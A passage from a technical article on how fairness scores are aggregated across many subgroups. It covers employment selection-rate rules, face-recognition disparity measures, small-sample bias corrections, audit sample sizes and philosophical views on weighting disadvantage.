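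Monnier and colleagues looked for the profiles whose ranks differed most between two rules. Switching from the sum of distances from the mean to the sum of pairwise gaps moved a profile by up to 285 places out of 1,000. Switching from the same sum to the largest single distance moved a profile by up to 853 places.

The correlations don't measure how often the rules would disagree about the models a developer is comparing. A random sample contains many pairs in which one profile is nearly even and the other is very uneven, and almost any rule ranks those pairs the same way. Models trained on the same data may have much closer scores, which would make reversals more common. But they often perform poorly on the same subgroups, so their profiles may have similar shapes and differ mainly in the size of the gaps, which would make reversals rarer. Finding out which effect is stronger would require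 repeating the calculation on many sets of real candidate models.

### Which pattern each rule penalises

Monnier and colleagues use these results to advise on choosing a rule. They suggest first deciding which pattern of inequality would be worst in a particular setting, then picking a rule that penalises it. They think no pattern is worst in every setting. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) also treats the choice of fairness metric as dependent on the problem.

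For an isolated subgroup, they recommend either the largest distance from the mean or the share of pairwise gaps above a high threshold. The first works well, giving the isolated profile 60 points and each of the others 40 in the table. The second is much less suitable when there are many subgroups. An isolated subgroup produces n − 1 large gaps out of n(n − 1)/2, so the share of large gaps is 2/n, which is 50 percent for four subgroups, 20 percent for ten and 3 percent for 60. Even with four subgroups, two blocks get a worse score than an isolated subgroup.

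This matters for one of their examples, a tool that predicts reoffending. They suppose that the main concern is wrongful imprisonment, so the base metric is the false positive rate, and that the worst outcome is one subgroup with a much higher risk than the rest. They suggest using the share of pairwise gaps above a high threshold. If one of ten subgroups had a false positive rate 40 points above all the others, the score would be 20 percent and would stay there however much worse that subgroup's rate became. The largest distance from the mean would be 36 points and would rise with the gap, so it seems the better choice.

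Two blocks affect more subgroups than an isolated case does, though each subgroup may be treated less badly. Monnier and colleagues recommend adding up the distances from the mean, or counting those above a low threshold. In the table, the two blocks have the highest sum, at 160, and no other profile scores more than 120. The count depends on the threshold. At 10 points, the isolated, two-block and gradual profiles all score 100 percent, because every subgroup in them is more than 10 points from the mean. At 30 points, only the two-block profile scores 100 percent.

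For a gradual spread, where differences are everywhere but few are large, Monnier and colleagues recommend either the share of pairwise gaps above a low threshold or the sum of pairwise gaps. The share gives the gradual profile the worst possible score, 100 percent. The sum rates it as less fair than the isolated profile but much fairer than the two blocks. They suggest the sum for the Adult data if the aim is to find broad and persistent inequality in income. Two blocks are also a broad inequality, so their high score doesn't count against the rule there.

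### When the rules must agree

With only two subgroups of equal size, rules based on differences must rank classifiers in the same order, except that a threshold indicator can produce ties. This is because there is only one gap, and a larger gap never improves the score. Rules based on ratios or mutual information can give a different order.

With more subgroups, the rules always agree if one profile has the same shape as another but smaller gaps. For example, classifiers A and D differ only in the fourth subgroup, where D makes fewer errors. No rule based on differences rates A as fairer than D, though some give both the same score.

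When every pairwise gap in one profile is at most as large as the corresponding gap in another, the same guarantee holds for any rule built from pairwise gaps that never improves when a gap grows. It also holds for the standard deviation and the largest distance from the mean, but it can fail for the mean absolute deviation. Suppose five subgroups have error rates of 10, 50, 50, 50 and 90 percent, and the last rate falls to 10. The gap between the first and last subgroups shrinks from 80 points to zero, and the other gaps stay the same size. But the mean falls from 50 to 34 percent, which leaves the three middle subgroups 16 points away from it, and the mean absolute deviation rises from 16 to 19.2 points.

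Rules can also agree in practice without any guarantee that they will. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, give an example from clustering, in which an algorithm sorts people into groups of similar cases without using labels. They call a clustering fair if each subgroup is spread over the clusters in the same proportions as the whole population. For each subgroup, they add up the differences between its proportions and the population's, then multiply the total by the subgroup's share of the population. Their main score is the largest of these products.

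They compared their algorithm with existing ones on four datasets with between 3 and 24 subgroups. Their algorithm still offered a competitive trade-off between fairness and cluster quality when they replaced the largest product with the sum of all the products. A ratio measure called Balance was usable on three of the datasets, where it mostly supported the same conclusion.

Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic, because the sum is at least the largest product and at most the number of subgroups times the largest product. In one comparison on the Adult data, with 16 subgroups, the largest product was 0.0002 for the new algorithm and 0.0158 for a rival called VFC. The new algorithm's sum was therefore at most 0.004, allowing for rounding, and VFC's was at least 0.0158, so the two rules had to rank the algorithms in the same order. When one method is far better than another, the choice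 between a sum and a maximum may not matter.

The same paper also contains an example where that choice makes a large difference. Each of 256 people is the only member of a subgroup defined by eight two-valued features. An algorithm puts everyone with one value of the first feature in cluster 1 and everyone else in cluster 2. Each person's product is only 1/256, so the largest product is close to zero, while the sum is 1, the highest value possible with two equal clusters. Lee and colleagues use the example to illustrate the weakness of size-weighted scores described in the previous section, but it also shows the risk of taking the maximum of such products.

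Fairness methods are also harder to compare because a developer usually trains each one to do well on a particular rule. *MIFair* (2026), which trains models to reduce mutual information, warns that judging rival methods by only one kind of measure would favour the methods built around that measure. Mutual information and pairwise gaps both reach zero when there is no bias, but they respond to different kinds of remaining inequality. In one of the paper's experiments, though, both measures showed less bias in an ordinary model's accuracy than in its selection rates.

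One response is to report results under more than one rule. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one measure for overall disparity and another, differential fairness, for the worst gap between intersectional groups. If the same model scores better on both, the choice of rule matters less; otherwise, readers can see that the ranking depends on it.

### The four-fifths rule and selection rates

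The best-known legal rule is the US four-fifths rule, the "80 percent rule" that Foulds and colleagues extended. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), its base metric is the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group, and its reference is the group with the highest rate. The rule divides each group's rate by the reference group's rate, and only the lowest ratio decides whether an employer passes.

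Two hypothetical employers each have four equally large groups of applicants. The first selects 50, 50, 50 and 41 percent of the applicants in its four groups, and the second selects 10, 10, 10 and 7 percent.

| Measure | 50, 50, 50, 41 | 10, 10, 10, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest selection rate ÷ highest | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Largest gap | 9 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
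| Highest rejection rate ÷ lowest | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Estimated effect size | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The first employer passes the four-fifths test and the second fails, although the first employer's gap is three times as large. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the fourth group gets 90 fewer jobs than each of the others at the first employer and 30 fewer at the second. The second employer also looks more even when measured by the ratio of rejection rates.

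The last row uses the kind of effect size that Scanlan recommends, which assumes that applicants' scores are normally distributed and that the employer selects everyone above a cut-off. Under these assumptions, the fourth group's average score would be 0.23 standard deviations below the others' at the first employer and 0.19 below at the second. By this measure, the two disparities are nearly the same size, and much of the difference in the other rows comes from how many people each employer selects.

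The four-fifths rule is reasonable for someone who cares about relative chances. An applicant from the fourth group is 30 percent less likely to get a job than an applicant from another group at the second employer, and 18 percent less likely at the first. Someone who cares about the number of lost jobs would prefer the difference in selection rates. Small numbers can also decide whether an employer passes the four-fifths rule. If the second employer has 100 applicants in each group, selecting one more person from the fourth group would raise the ratio from 0.7 to 0.8, which is enough to pass.

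New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, uses a similar ratio for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. The categories cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no pass mark, so it never reduces the list to a single score. Readers who want to compare two tools have to choose a meta-metric themselves.

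For tools that score applicants, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a category that scores above the whole sample's median. This can make a tool look more even than it is in use. Suppose scores are normally distributed and one category's mean is 0.23 standard deviations lower than the others'. At a cut-off that half of the other applicants pass, which is close to the median, the ratio of the category's pass rate to theirs is about 0.82. If an employer uses the same scores but sets the cut-off so that only a tenth of the other applicants pass, the ratio falls to about 0.66.

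### The legal status of the four-fifths rule in 2026

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines deal with "disparate impact", meaning a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another. In 2023, the EEOC published *Title VII and AI* (2023) to explain how the existing requirements might apply to hiring tools that use AI. (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that prohibits employment discrimination.)

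In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected this approach, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The opinion argues mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make race-based decisions to avoid it. It would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It still allows statistics as part of the evidence of intent, so a comparison of selection rates could remain relevant even if it no longer created a presumption against the employer.

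Former agency leaders dispute this reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court, in decisions over many years, has treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible.

The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines and describes them as still in effect. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its version. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had appeared. The EEOC has said its decision would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

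Private employers still can't safely ignore disparate impact. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the recent federal actions are not binding and that many states have been amending their laws to allow disparate-impact claims. The four-fifths figure may therefore outlast the federal policy behind it, though its weight as legal evidence is less certain than it was a few years ago.

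### What the software calculates by default

The software library Fairlearn calculates a chosen base metric for each group and can compare the groups by difference or ratio. By default, the difference is the highest value minus the lowest, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. Both are worst-case rules, but they rank the two employers above in opposite orders. A user can instead choose the largest difference from the overall value, which is 6.75 points for the first employer and 2.25 for the second.

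Its standard function for equalised odds takes the worst case twice. It finds the range of true positive rates and the range of false positive rates across groups, then by default reports the larger range. A model with ranges of 10 and 10 points therefore gets the same score as one with ranges of 10 and 0.

The basic group measures in IBM's AI Fairness 360 compare the pooled rates of two sets of groups, which the user labels privileged and unprivileged. The result therefore depends on how the user divides the groups. For the first employer, if the first two groups are privileged and the last two unprivileged, the pooled selection rates are 50 and 45.5 percent, so the gap is 4.5 points and the ratio is 0.91. If only the fourth group is unprivileged, the gap is 9 points and the ratio is 0.82. Pooling can hide an isolated subgroup just as grouping by a single feature can.

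The defaults can still be reasonable, because many users have only two groups, and most of the alternatives would then rank the classifiers the same way. But someone who reports Fairlearn's default score for ten subgroups is using a worst-case rule, whether or not they meant to.

### Rules for face recognition

Researchers who test face recognition have developed their own rules. A face-verification system compares two images and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Each demographic group has its own value of each rate, even when the system uses the same threshold for everyone.

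De Freitas Pereira and Marcel proposed the fairness discrepancy rate (FDR) in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020). It is

FDR = 1 − [α · (range of false match rates) + (1 − α) · (range of false non-match rates)]

where α now sets how much false matches count relative to false non-matches. A score of 1 is perfectly fair. They tested it on two synthetic systems, each with three demographic groups. As they tightened the threshold to allow fewer false matches, the score stayed stable for the fair system and fell substantially for the unfair one.

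The FDR uses differences in error rates, so disparities in false matches hardly affect it when false matches are far rarer than false non-matches, as they often are. Suppose the false match rates of two groups are 1 and 8 in 10,000. With equal weights on the two error types, this eightfold disparity lowers the FDR by 0.00035, while a gap of one percentage point in false non-match rates lowers it by 0.005.

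Patrick Grother's report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead used ratios, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The report's inequity rate is based on the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, for each type of error. A second NIST measure divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) is less sensitive than the lowest rate to a single group with an unusually low error rate.

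Howard and colleagues, who had pointed out the scaling problem with the FDR, proposed another solution in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022). Their Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) adapts the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) gives the full formula, which for each type of error simplifies to

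G = (average gap between pairs of groups) / (2 × mean error rate)

The coefficient G includes a correction for small numbers of groups, without which it would be too low. GARBE is the weighted average of G for false matches and G for false non-matches. It runs from 0, when all groups have equal rates, to 1, when one group has all the errors.

The four rules treat the following false match rates, given per 10,000 comparisons, quite differently:

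| Measure | 1, 1, 1, 8 | 1, 1, 8, 8 | 1, 8, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, as in the FDR | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Highest ÷ lowest | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest ÷ geometric mean | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Corrected Gini coefficient | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The first two rules give all three systems the same score. The other two score the third system as the fairest, although two groups get eight times as many false matches under it as under the first system and no group gets fewer. Their scores fall because each added group with a high rate raises the average against which they measure the disparity. This is another case of levelling down, and a serious weakness if anyone uses GARBE to choose between systems without looking at the error rates.

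*Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) ran a similar comparison on simulated systems with four groups. Six of them had the same lowest and highest levels of disadvantage, in a ratio of 2 to 5, and differed in the levels of the other two groups. The inequity rate was 10.20 and the FDR 0.9933 for all six. GARBE ranged from 0.0682 to 0.0909 and was worst for the system with two groups at each extreme. The paper's own measure, based on summed differences between groups, was worst for the system with three groups at the higher level. As in the results of Monnier and colleagues, rules that use only the extremes produce ties, and the rules that break the ties differ on which system is worst.

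The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 covers how to report differences in biometric performance between demographic groups, but it does not settle on a single formula. Its final draft included several measures, one of them Gini-based, according to *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024). *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (March 2026) tests how well general-purpose AI models verify faces, mainly using measures equivalent to the standard's false-match measures.

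Howard and colleagues also warn that regrouping people can change the Gini coefficient. In their example, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, which gives a corrected coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10, and the coefficient falls to zero. This result depends on using counts. If the numbers were error rates in equally large groups, the merged group would still have a rate of 5, and the coefficient would rise to 0.33. Either way, their advice to report the grouping variables and the size of each group is sensible.

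Both NIST ratios are undefined when a small group has no recorded errors, because their denominators, the lowest rate and the geometric mean, are then zero. The Balance measure used in clustering has a similar problem, since it is zero whenever a cluster contains nobody from some subgroup. Lee and colleagues reported Balance for only three of their four datasets, because the smallest subgroup in the other one had fewer members than there were clusters.

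## Estimating unfairness when subgroups are many and small

Small subgroups also distort scores that are always defined. An audit estimates error rates from a limited number of test cases, and an estimate from ten people is often 10 percentage points too high or too low. Deviation measures count these chance differences along with the real ones, so a classifier tends to look less fair than it is.

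### How noise adds to the score

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 20 percent in each of 100 subgroups, and the test data contain 50 people from each. The classifier is perfectly fair, but the observed error rates will typically run from about 7 to 35 percent, a range of 28 points.

Lum and colleagues worked out how much this noise adds to the variance. Write L_s for a subgroup's true risk, L̂_s for its observed risk and v_s for the sampling variance, which is the variance of L̂_s over repeated test samples. For an error rate measured on m_s people, v_s = L_s(1 − L_s)/m_s. With n equally weighted subgroups, the derivation goes as follows:

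1. The squared distances of the observed risks from their mean add up to L̂_1² + … + L̂_n² minus n times the squared mean.
2. On average, noise raises each L̂_s² by v_s and raises the squared mean by (v_1 + … + v_n)/n².
3. The sum in step 1 is therefore too large by (1 − 1/n)·(v_1 + … + v_n) on average.

Dividing by n − 1, the usual divisor for estimating a variance, gives

expected observed variance = true variance + (v_1 + … + v_n)/n

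In the example, each v_s is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032. The true variance is zero, so the observed variance averages 0.0032, an apparent standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality to two other measures, the mean absolute deviation and the largest distance from the mean. By this inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The same argument covers every convex measure, including all of Williamson and Menon's fairness risk measures, so estimates of aggregators are inflated too. In the example, an auditor who reports the maximum will typically report about 35 percent when the true figure is 20 percent.

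In simulations that split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 subgroups, every meta-metric tested, including ratios and the generalized entropy index, had the same upward bias, which grew with the number of subgroups. If true accuracy is 90 percent for everyone, the standard deviation of measured accuracy across subgroups is about 1.3 percentage points for 10 subgroups of 500 people and 4.2 points for 100 subgroups of 50. This can mislead anyone who compares two sensitive features. For example, a spam filter could look less fair by language than by age simply because there are more languages than age bands.

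Noise matters less when the true differences are large. If accuracy rises evenly from 10 to 90 percent across 100 subgroups of 50 people, noise raises the standard deviation only from 23.4 to 24.3 points.

### When a few people set the score

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that one model's equalised odds difference on a COMPAS test set of 1,235 people was 1.000, the worst possible score. Without the test set's seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, it was 0.296.

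Small groups can also change whether a fairness method appears to help or harm. On US census data, a correction for demographic parity seemed to widen one model's largest gap in selection rates from 30.2 to 37.3 percentage points. With groups of fewer than 30 test records excluded (30 of the 20,000 records in total), the same correction narrowed the gap from 30.2 to 7.8 points.

Leaving out small groups makes the score more stable but removes their members from the audit. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise groups that are already marginalised.

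### Correcting the variance

Since the formula gives the size of the excess, we can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average estimated v_s

Lum and colleagues trace this estimator to the statistician William Cochran, who introduced it in 1954. It later became popular in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Lum and colleagues estimate v_s by L̂_s(1 − L̂_s)/m_s and replace the estimator's value with zero when it is negative.

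The correction was tested in four scenarios, each with 100 subgroups and about 5,000 people. The subgroups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and accuracy was either 80 percent in every subgroup or spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent across subgroups. Over 1,000 runs of each scenario, the corrected estimates centred on the true variance.

On average, the estimate of v_s equals the true value times (m_s − 1)/m_s, so it is 2 percent too low for a subgroup of 50 and 50 percent too low for a subgroup of two. A subgroup of one always has an observed error rate of 0 or 100 percent, so its estimated noise is zero and it gets no correction. This matters in practice because many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data have only one member. Dividing by m_s − 1 instead of m_s removes the shortfall for subgroups of two or more, but noise can't be estimated from a single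 prediction.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A corrected score still needs a confidence interval, which we usually compute with the bootstrap. We sample people from each subgroup with replacement, drawing as many as the subgroup contains, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. We then recompute the score, and repeat both steps many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

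The trouble is that resampling adds a second round of noise. The observed risks already scatter around the true ones, and the resampled risks scatter around the observed ones by nearly as much again. The total sampling variance of a resampled error rate is

2·L_s(1 − L_s)/m_s − L_s(1 − L_s)/m_s²

In the example with 100 subgroups, the excess is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032, so the ordinary correction removes only about half of it. Lum and colleagues therefore use what they call the double correction, which subtracts an estimate of the whole expression from each bootstrap result. The table shows how often the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true variance.

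| Subgroup sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a classifier on the Adult data and measured the variance of its true positive rate by race and by age band. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both features, which would normally count as strong evidence of disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The smallest age band had only about 15 people in the test data. The true rates may still differ, but these data can't rule out that they are equal.

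The range and CVaR have no equally simple correction, which is a good reason to report the variance, or its square root, when subgroups are many and small.

### How many people an audit needs

Even after correcting the variance, we need enough people from each subgroup to tell which subgroups have high error rates. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three two-valued features, a three-valued gender feature, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities define 2,592 subgroups. To estimate a subgroup's error rate of about 20 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs about 246 people from that subgroup. Doing this for every subgroup would take nearly 640,000 people whose true labels are known.

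An auditor who only wants to know whether any disparity exists might need fewer samples. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) study this easier problem in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*. They take the gap between each subgroup's rate and the weighted average of all the rates. The test must distinguish whether a summary of these gaps is zero or at least ε, with no guarantee for values in between.

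Even the easier problem requires a great deal of data when the summary is the largest gap. With n equally common subgroups and random sampling, it takes at least on the order of n/ε² people. This is because only one subgroup may differ, and detecting a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² of its members, who make up about 1/n of the sample. For 1,024 subgroups and an ε of 10 percentage points, the bound implies that no test can be right 99 percent of the time with fewer than about 33,500 people.

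They therefore replace the largest gap with CVaR, applied here to the gaps instead of the subgroup risks. At α = 0.9 with equal weights, this is the average of the largest tenth of the gaps. For fixed ε and α, the number of people needed grows at most as the square root of the number of subgroups. Going from 1,000 subgroups to a million would multiply this bound by about 32 instead of 1,000.

The test has four steps:

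1. Sample people and sort them into subgroups.
2. In each subgroup with at least two people, compute the share of pairs in which both have the outcome of interest, such as a wrong prediction.
3. Take the weighted sum of these shares, scaled up to allow for subgroups with fewer than two people in the sample, and subtract the square of the estimated overall rate.
4. Report a disparity if the result is at least (1 − α)ε²/2.

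If a subgroup's error rate is L_s, two randomly chosen members are both misclassified with probability L_s². The fraction of pairs in which both members are misclassified therefore estimates L_s² without the extra v_s that inflates L̂_s². Step 3 estimates the variance between subgroups, so the procedure is in effect another way of making Lum and colleagues' correction.

The variance is enough for the test because it is always at least (1 − α) times the square of the CVaR. So if the CVaR is at least ε, the variance is at least (1 − α)ε², and the threshold in step 4 is half of that.

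The square root also comes from counting pairs. N people spread at random over n equally common subgroups form about N²/(2n) pairs from the same subgroup, so such pairs start to appear when N is around √n, while most subgroups still have nobody in the sample. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that no test based on random samples can improve on this growth rate when the subgroups have equal weights.

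The result assumes a yes-or-no outcome and that no subgroup has a weight above 1 − α. The reduction in sample size also depends on keeping α well below 1, because as α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the largest gap and the required sample size is again of order n.

### Sampling two people from each chosen subgroup

An auditor who can choose whom to sample can remove the dependence on n altogether. Monteiro Paes and colleagues select subgroups at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and take two people from each selected subgroup. The number of people needed is then of the order of

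1/(ε⁴(1 − α)²)

however many subgroups there are. This requires the auditor to be able to find two members of any subgroup on demand. Each subgroup's weight must also be below a small constant times ε⁴. With ε at 10 points, ε⁴ is 1/10,000, so even if the constant were 1, there would have to be at least 10,000 subgroups. The result is therefore about audits with enormous numbers of subgroups, and offers no guarantee for an audit with 40.

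In simulations with 1,024 equally common subgroups, this scheme made almost no errors with only 100 samples. With 512 ordinary random samples, the CVaR test did about as well as a simple test of the largest gap, but it had a clearer advantage when some subgroups were much more common than others. The simulations suited CVaR because a fifth of the subgroups had an outcome rate of 5 percent and the rest had 50 percent.

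The drawback of this saving is that a few badly served subgroups can go unnoticed. Suppose that one of 1,024 equally weighted subgroups has an error rate 50 points above all the others. At α = 0.9, CVaR averages its gap with those of about 100 other subgroups, which gives only about half a percentage point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss gaps for very rare and unsampled groups, though they expect this to be uncommon in practice.

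The test can also exaggerate small, widespread gaps. Suppose half the subgroups are 3 points above the average and half are 3 points below. The CVaR is 3 points and the variance is 0.0009. With α = 0.9 and ε at 10 points, the threshold is 0.0005, so given enough data the test would come out positive, indicating a CVaR of at least 10 points. A positive result is evidence that the subgroups differ, but not that they differ by ε, and it doesn't identify the subgroups responsible.

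Their paper overstates one practical result. It says that with 50,000 samples and ε at 10 points, an auditor can't test the largest gap across 18 two-valued features but can test CVaR at α = 0.9 across 25. Both figures come from lower bounds on the probability of error. A lower bound can show that a test must fail, which justifies the first claim, but it can't show that a test will succeed, so it doesn't justify the second.

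### The charge of lowering the bar

Himmelreich and colleagues object to measures that make small groups easier to handle by applying a weaker fairness standard to them. They propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness.

Minimal Justice requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups than for others. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that multiplying a gap by the group's size, as Kearns and colleagues do, violates this requirement. Foulds and colleagues made a similar objection. Himmelreich and colleagues add that disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data, so a group that looks small in an audit may be large in the population. CVaR over gaps has a similar problem if it weights subgroups by population share, but not if it weights them equally.

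Consistent Conceptualization requires a formula to apply the idea of fairness behind it without exceptions. If fairness means equality, it has to mean equality for everyone. Molina and Loiseau propose a measure that limits the expected number of people who face more than a given amount of discrimination. Himmelreich and colleagues fault it because a classifier can pass even if it treats a few people terribly. They don't discuss CVaR over gaps, but it seems open to the same objection, since it allows severe gaps in a few subgroups.

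Incentive Compatibility requires that a measure not reward people for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Suppose a model's accuracy is 15 percent in one group and 85 percent overall. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the size-weighted gap is 0.7 points. If an auditor collects more data on the group until it makes up 20 percent, and neither accuracy changes, the gap rises to 14 points. On real datasets, the gap mostly rose when Himmelreich and colleagues added data on a small subgroup alone, and stayed level or fell when the whole dataset grew in proportion. An auditor could remove the incentive to collect less data on the group by taking its share from a census instead of from the test data.

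### Two scores based on confidence intervals

As an illustration, Himmelreich and colleagues propose two scores that require good enough accuracy in every group instead of equal accuracy. For a group with observed accuracy a and m members, they compute

a ± 1.64·√(a(1 − a)/m)

The "optimist's" score is the lowest upper limit across groups, and the "pessimist's" score is the lowest lower limit. The optimist presumes that a model is fair, and the pessimist presumes that it is unfair, until the data show otherwise.

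Suppose accuracy is 80 percent in a group of 1,000 people and 70 percent in a group of 20. The limits are 77.9 and 82.1 percent for the large group, and 53.2 and 86.8 percent for the small group. The optimist's score is 82.1, the large group's upper limit, even though the small group has the lower observed accuracy. The pessimist's score is 53.2, the small group's lower limit.

Himmelreich and colleagues say that both scores satisfy Minimal Justice because the required accuracy is the same for every group. But under the optimist's score, a small group can still do worse than a large one before being flagged, which brings back some of the leniency they criticise. This leniency depends on the number of people tested, not on the group's share of the population, so more data can remove it.

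They acknowledge that the optimist's score could in principle discourage data collection, since more evidence might reveal a problem. To check, they trained models on 18 standard datasets with growing amounts of data from the subgroup that determined each score. Accuracy and both scores generally rose, so they found no sign of a perverse incentive. But they measured accuracy partly on people the models had trained on, so the pattern might be weaker on new cases.

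The detailed results also show how much the choice of score matters. On the Adult data, the optimist's score is 81 percent, based on 4,256 white men in their fifties, and the pessimist's is 69 percent, based on ten men in their sixties in the "other" race category. In another dataset, the pessimist's score is based on one person and comes out at −11 percent, which is impossible for an accuracy. The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails for tiny groups. It also gives an interval of zero width whenever every prediction is right, so three correct predictions out of three would give a lower limit of 100 percent, whereas an exact calculation gives about 37 percent.

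Testing many groups at once raises a further problem for the optimist. If 100 independent groups all just meet the required accuracy and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 percent. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest dividing the 5 percent by the number of groups, but leave overlapping groups for future work. The pessimist doesn't need this adjustment, because a model passes only if every group does.

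### Subgroups too small to judge

Some groups are so small that no pattern of predictions could count as significant evidence against a model. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when this happens for selection rates. They use a large-sample test when each prediction was given to at least 30 people inside the group and at least 30 outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the rates.

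If half of the population gets a negative prediction, a group of ten needs at least nine negative predictions before the method detects a disadvantage at the 5 percent level. If 90 percent of the population gets one, the method can't detect a disadvantage at that level in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member gets a negative prediction.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their method with a fixed limit of 10 points on the gap, using 20 random splits of the data. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same answer in every split. For one large group in the Adult data, the gap was below 10 points but still statistically significant. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that audits should use tests like these instead of comparing a single estimate with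 a fixed limit. Auditors still have to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, because with enough people even a trivial gap becomes significant.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* combines the two by scoring only the part of a gap that noise can't explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. For example, a gap of 12 points scores 4 if its interval runs from 4 to 20, and 0 if it runs from −3 to 27. The overall score is the average significant excess over all subgroups.

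This score understates unfairness, while the uncorrected variance exaggerates it. If a true gap is 10 points and its estimate has a standard error of 5, the significant excess averages about 2 points. The score understates unfairness most for small groups, so it seems to conflict with Minimal Justice.

The same paper uses this idea in training, by reducing the fairness penalty on gaps that the data don't clearly support. On German Credit, a small lending dataset where almost no gap was statistically significant, the method kept the prediction loss at about 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the significance threshold, the loss rose to about 0.69, the same as for a model that gives everyone a 50 percent probability. The paper acknowledges a drawback of the method: a real disparity in a small group may go uncorrected because the data can't confirm it.

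*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives a procedure that recommends fixing the model, collecting more data, monitoring the gap or taking no action. The recommendation depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the gap exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of its confidence interval and the number of relevant cases in the subgroup. For a large gap in a tiny subgroup, the procedure would usually recommend collecting more data because the evidence is limited.

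In simulations, this reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2 percent compared with acting on the gap alone, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed disparities. Real audits have no ground truth about when someone should have intervened, so Fan and Wang check whether the recommendations on benchmark data stay the same when they resample the test cases. They caution that a stable recommendation isn't necessarily morally or legally correct.

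## What each rule assumes about whose disadvantage counts

More data can show an auditor how large each subgroup's disadvantage is, but not whether one large disadvantage is worse than several smaller ones. Philosophers and economists have long debated the same question about income and wellbeing. Williamson and Menon connect two of their answers to the limits of CVaR, associating the mean with the economist John Harsanyi and the maximum with the philosopher John Rawls.

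### Harsanyi's argument for the average

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks us to judge a society as if we didn't know which of its n members we would be and had a 1/n chance of being each one. Harsanyi argues that a rational person would then choose the society with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much outcomes matter to the person who gets them. Because the chances are equal, expected utility is the average utility of the members.

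Suppose a classifier's errors harm everyone equally. The chance of being misclassified is then the overall error rate, so Harsanyi's chooser would rank D first, followed by A, B and C. If errors harmed some people more, we would change the loss and still take the average. Errors in the fourth subgroup would have to be nine times as harmful as other errors for A and C to tie.

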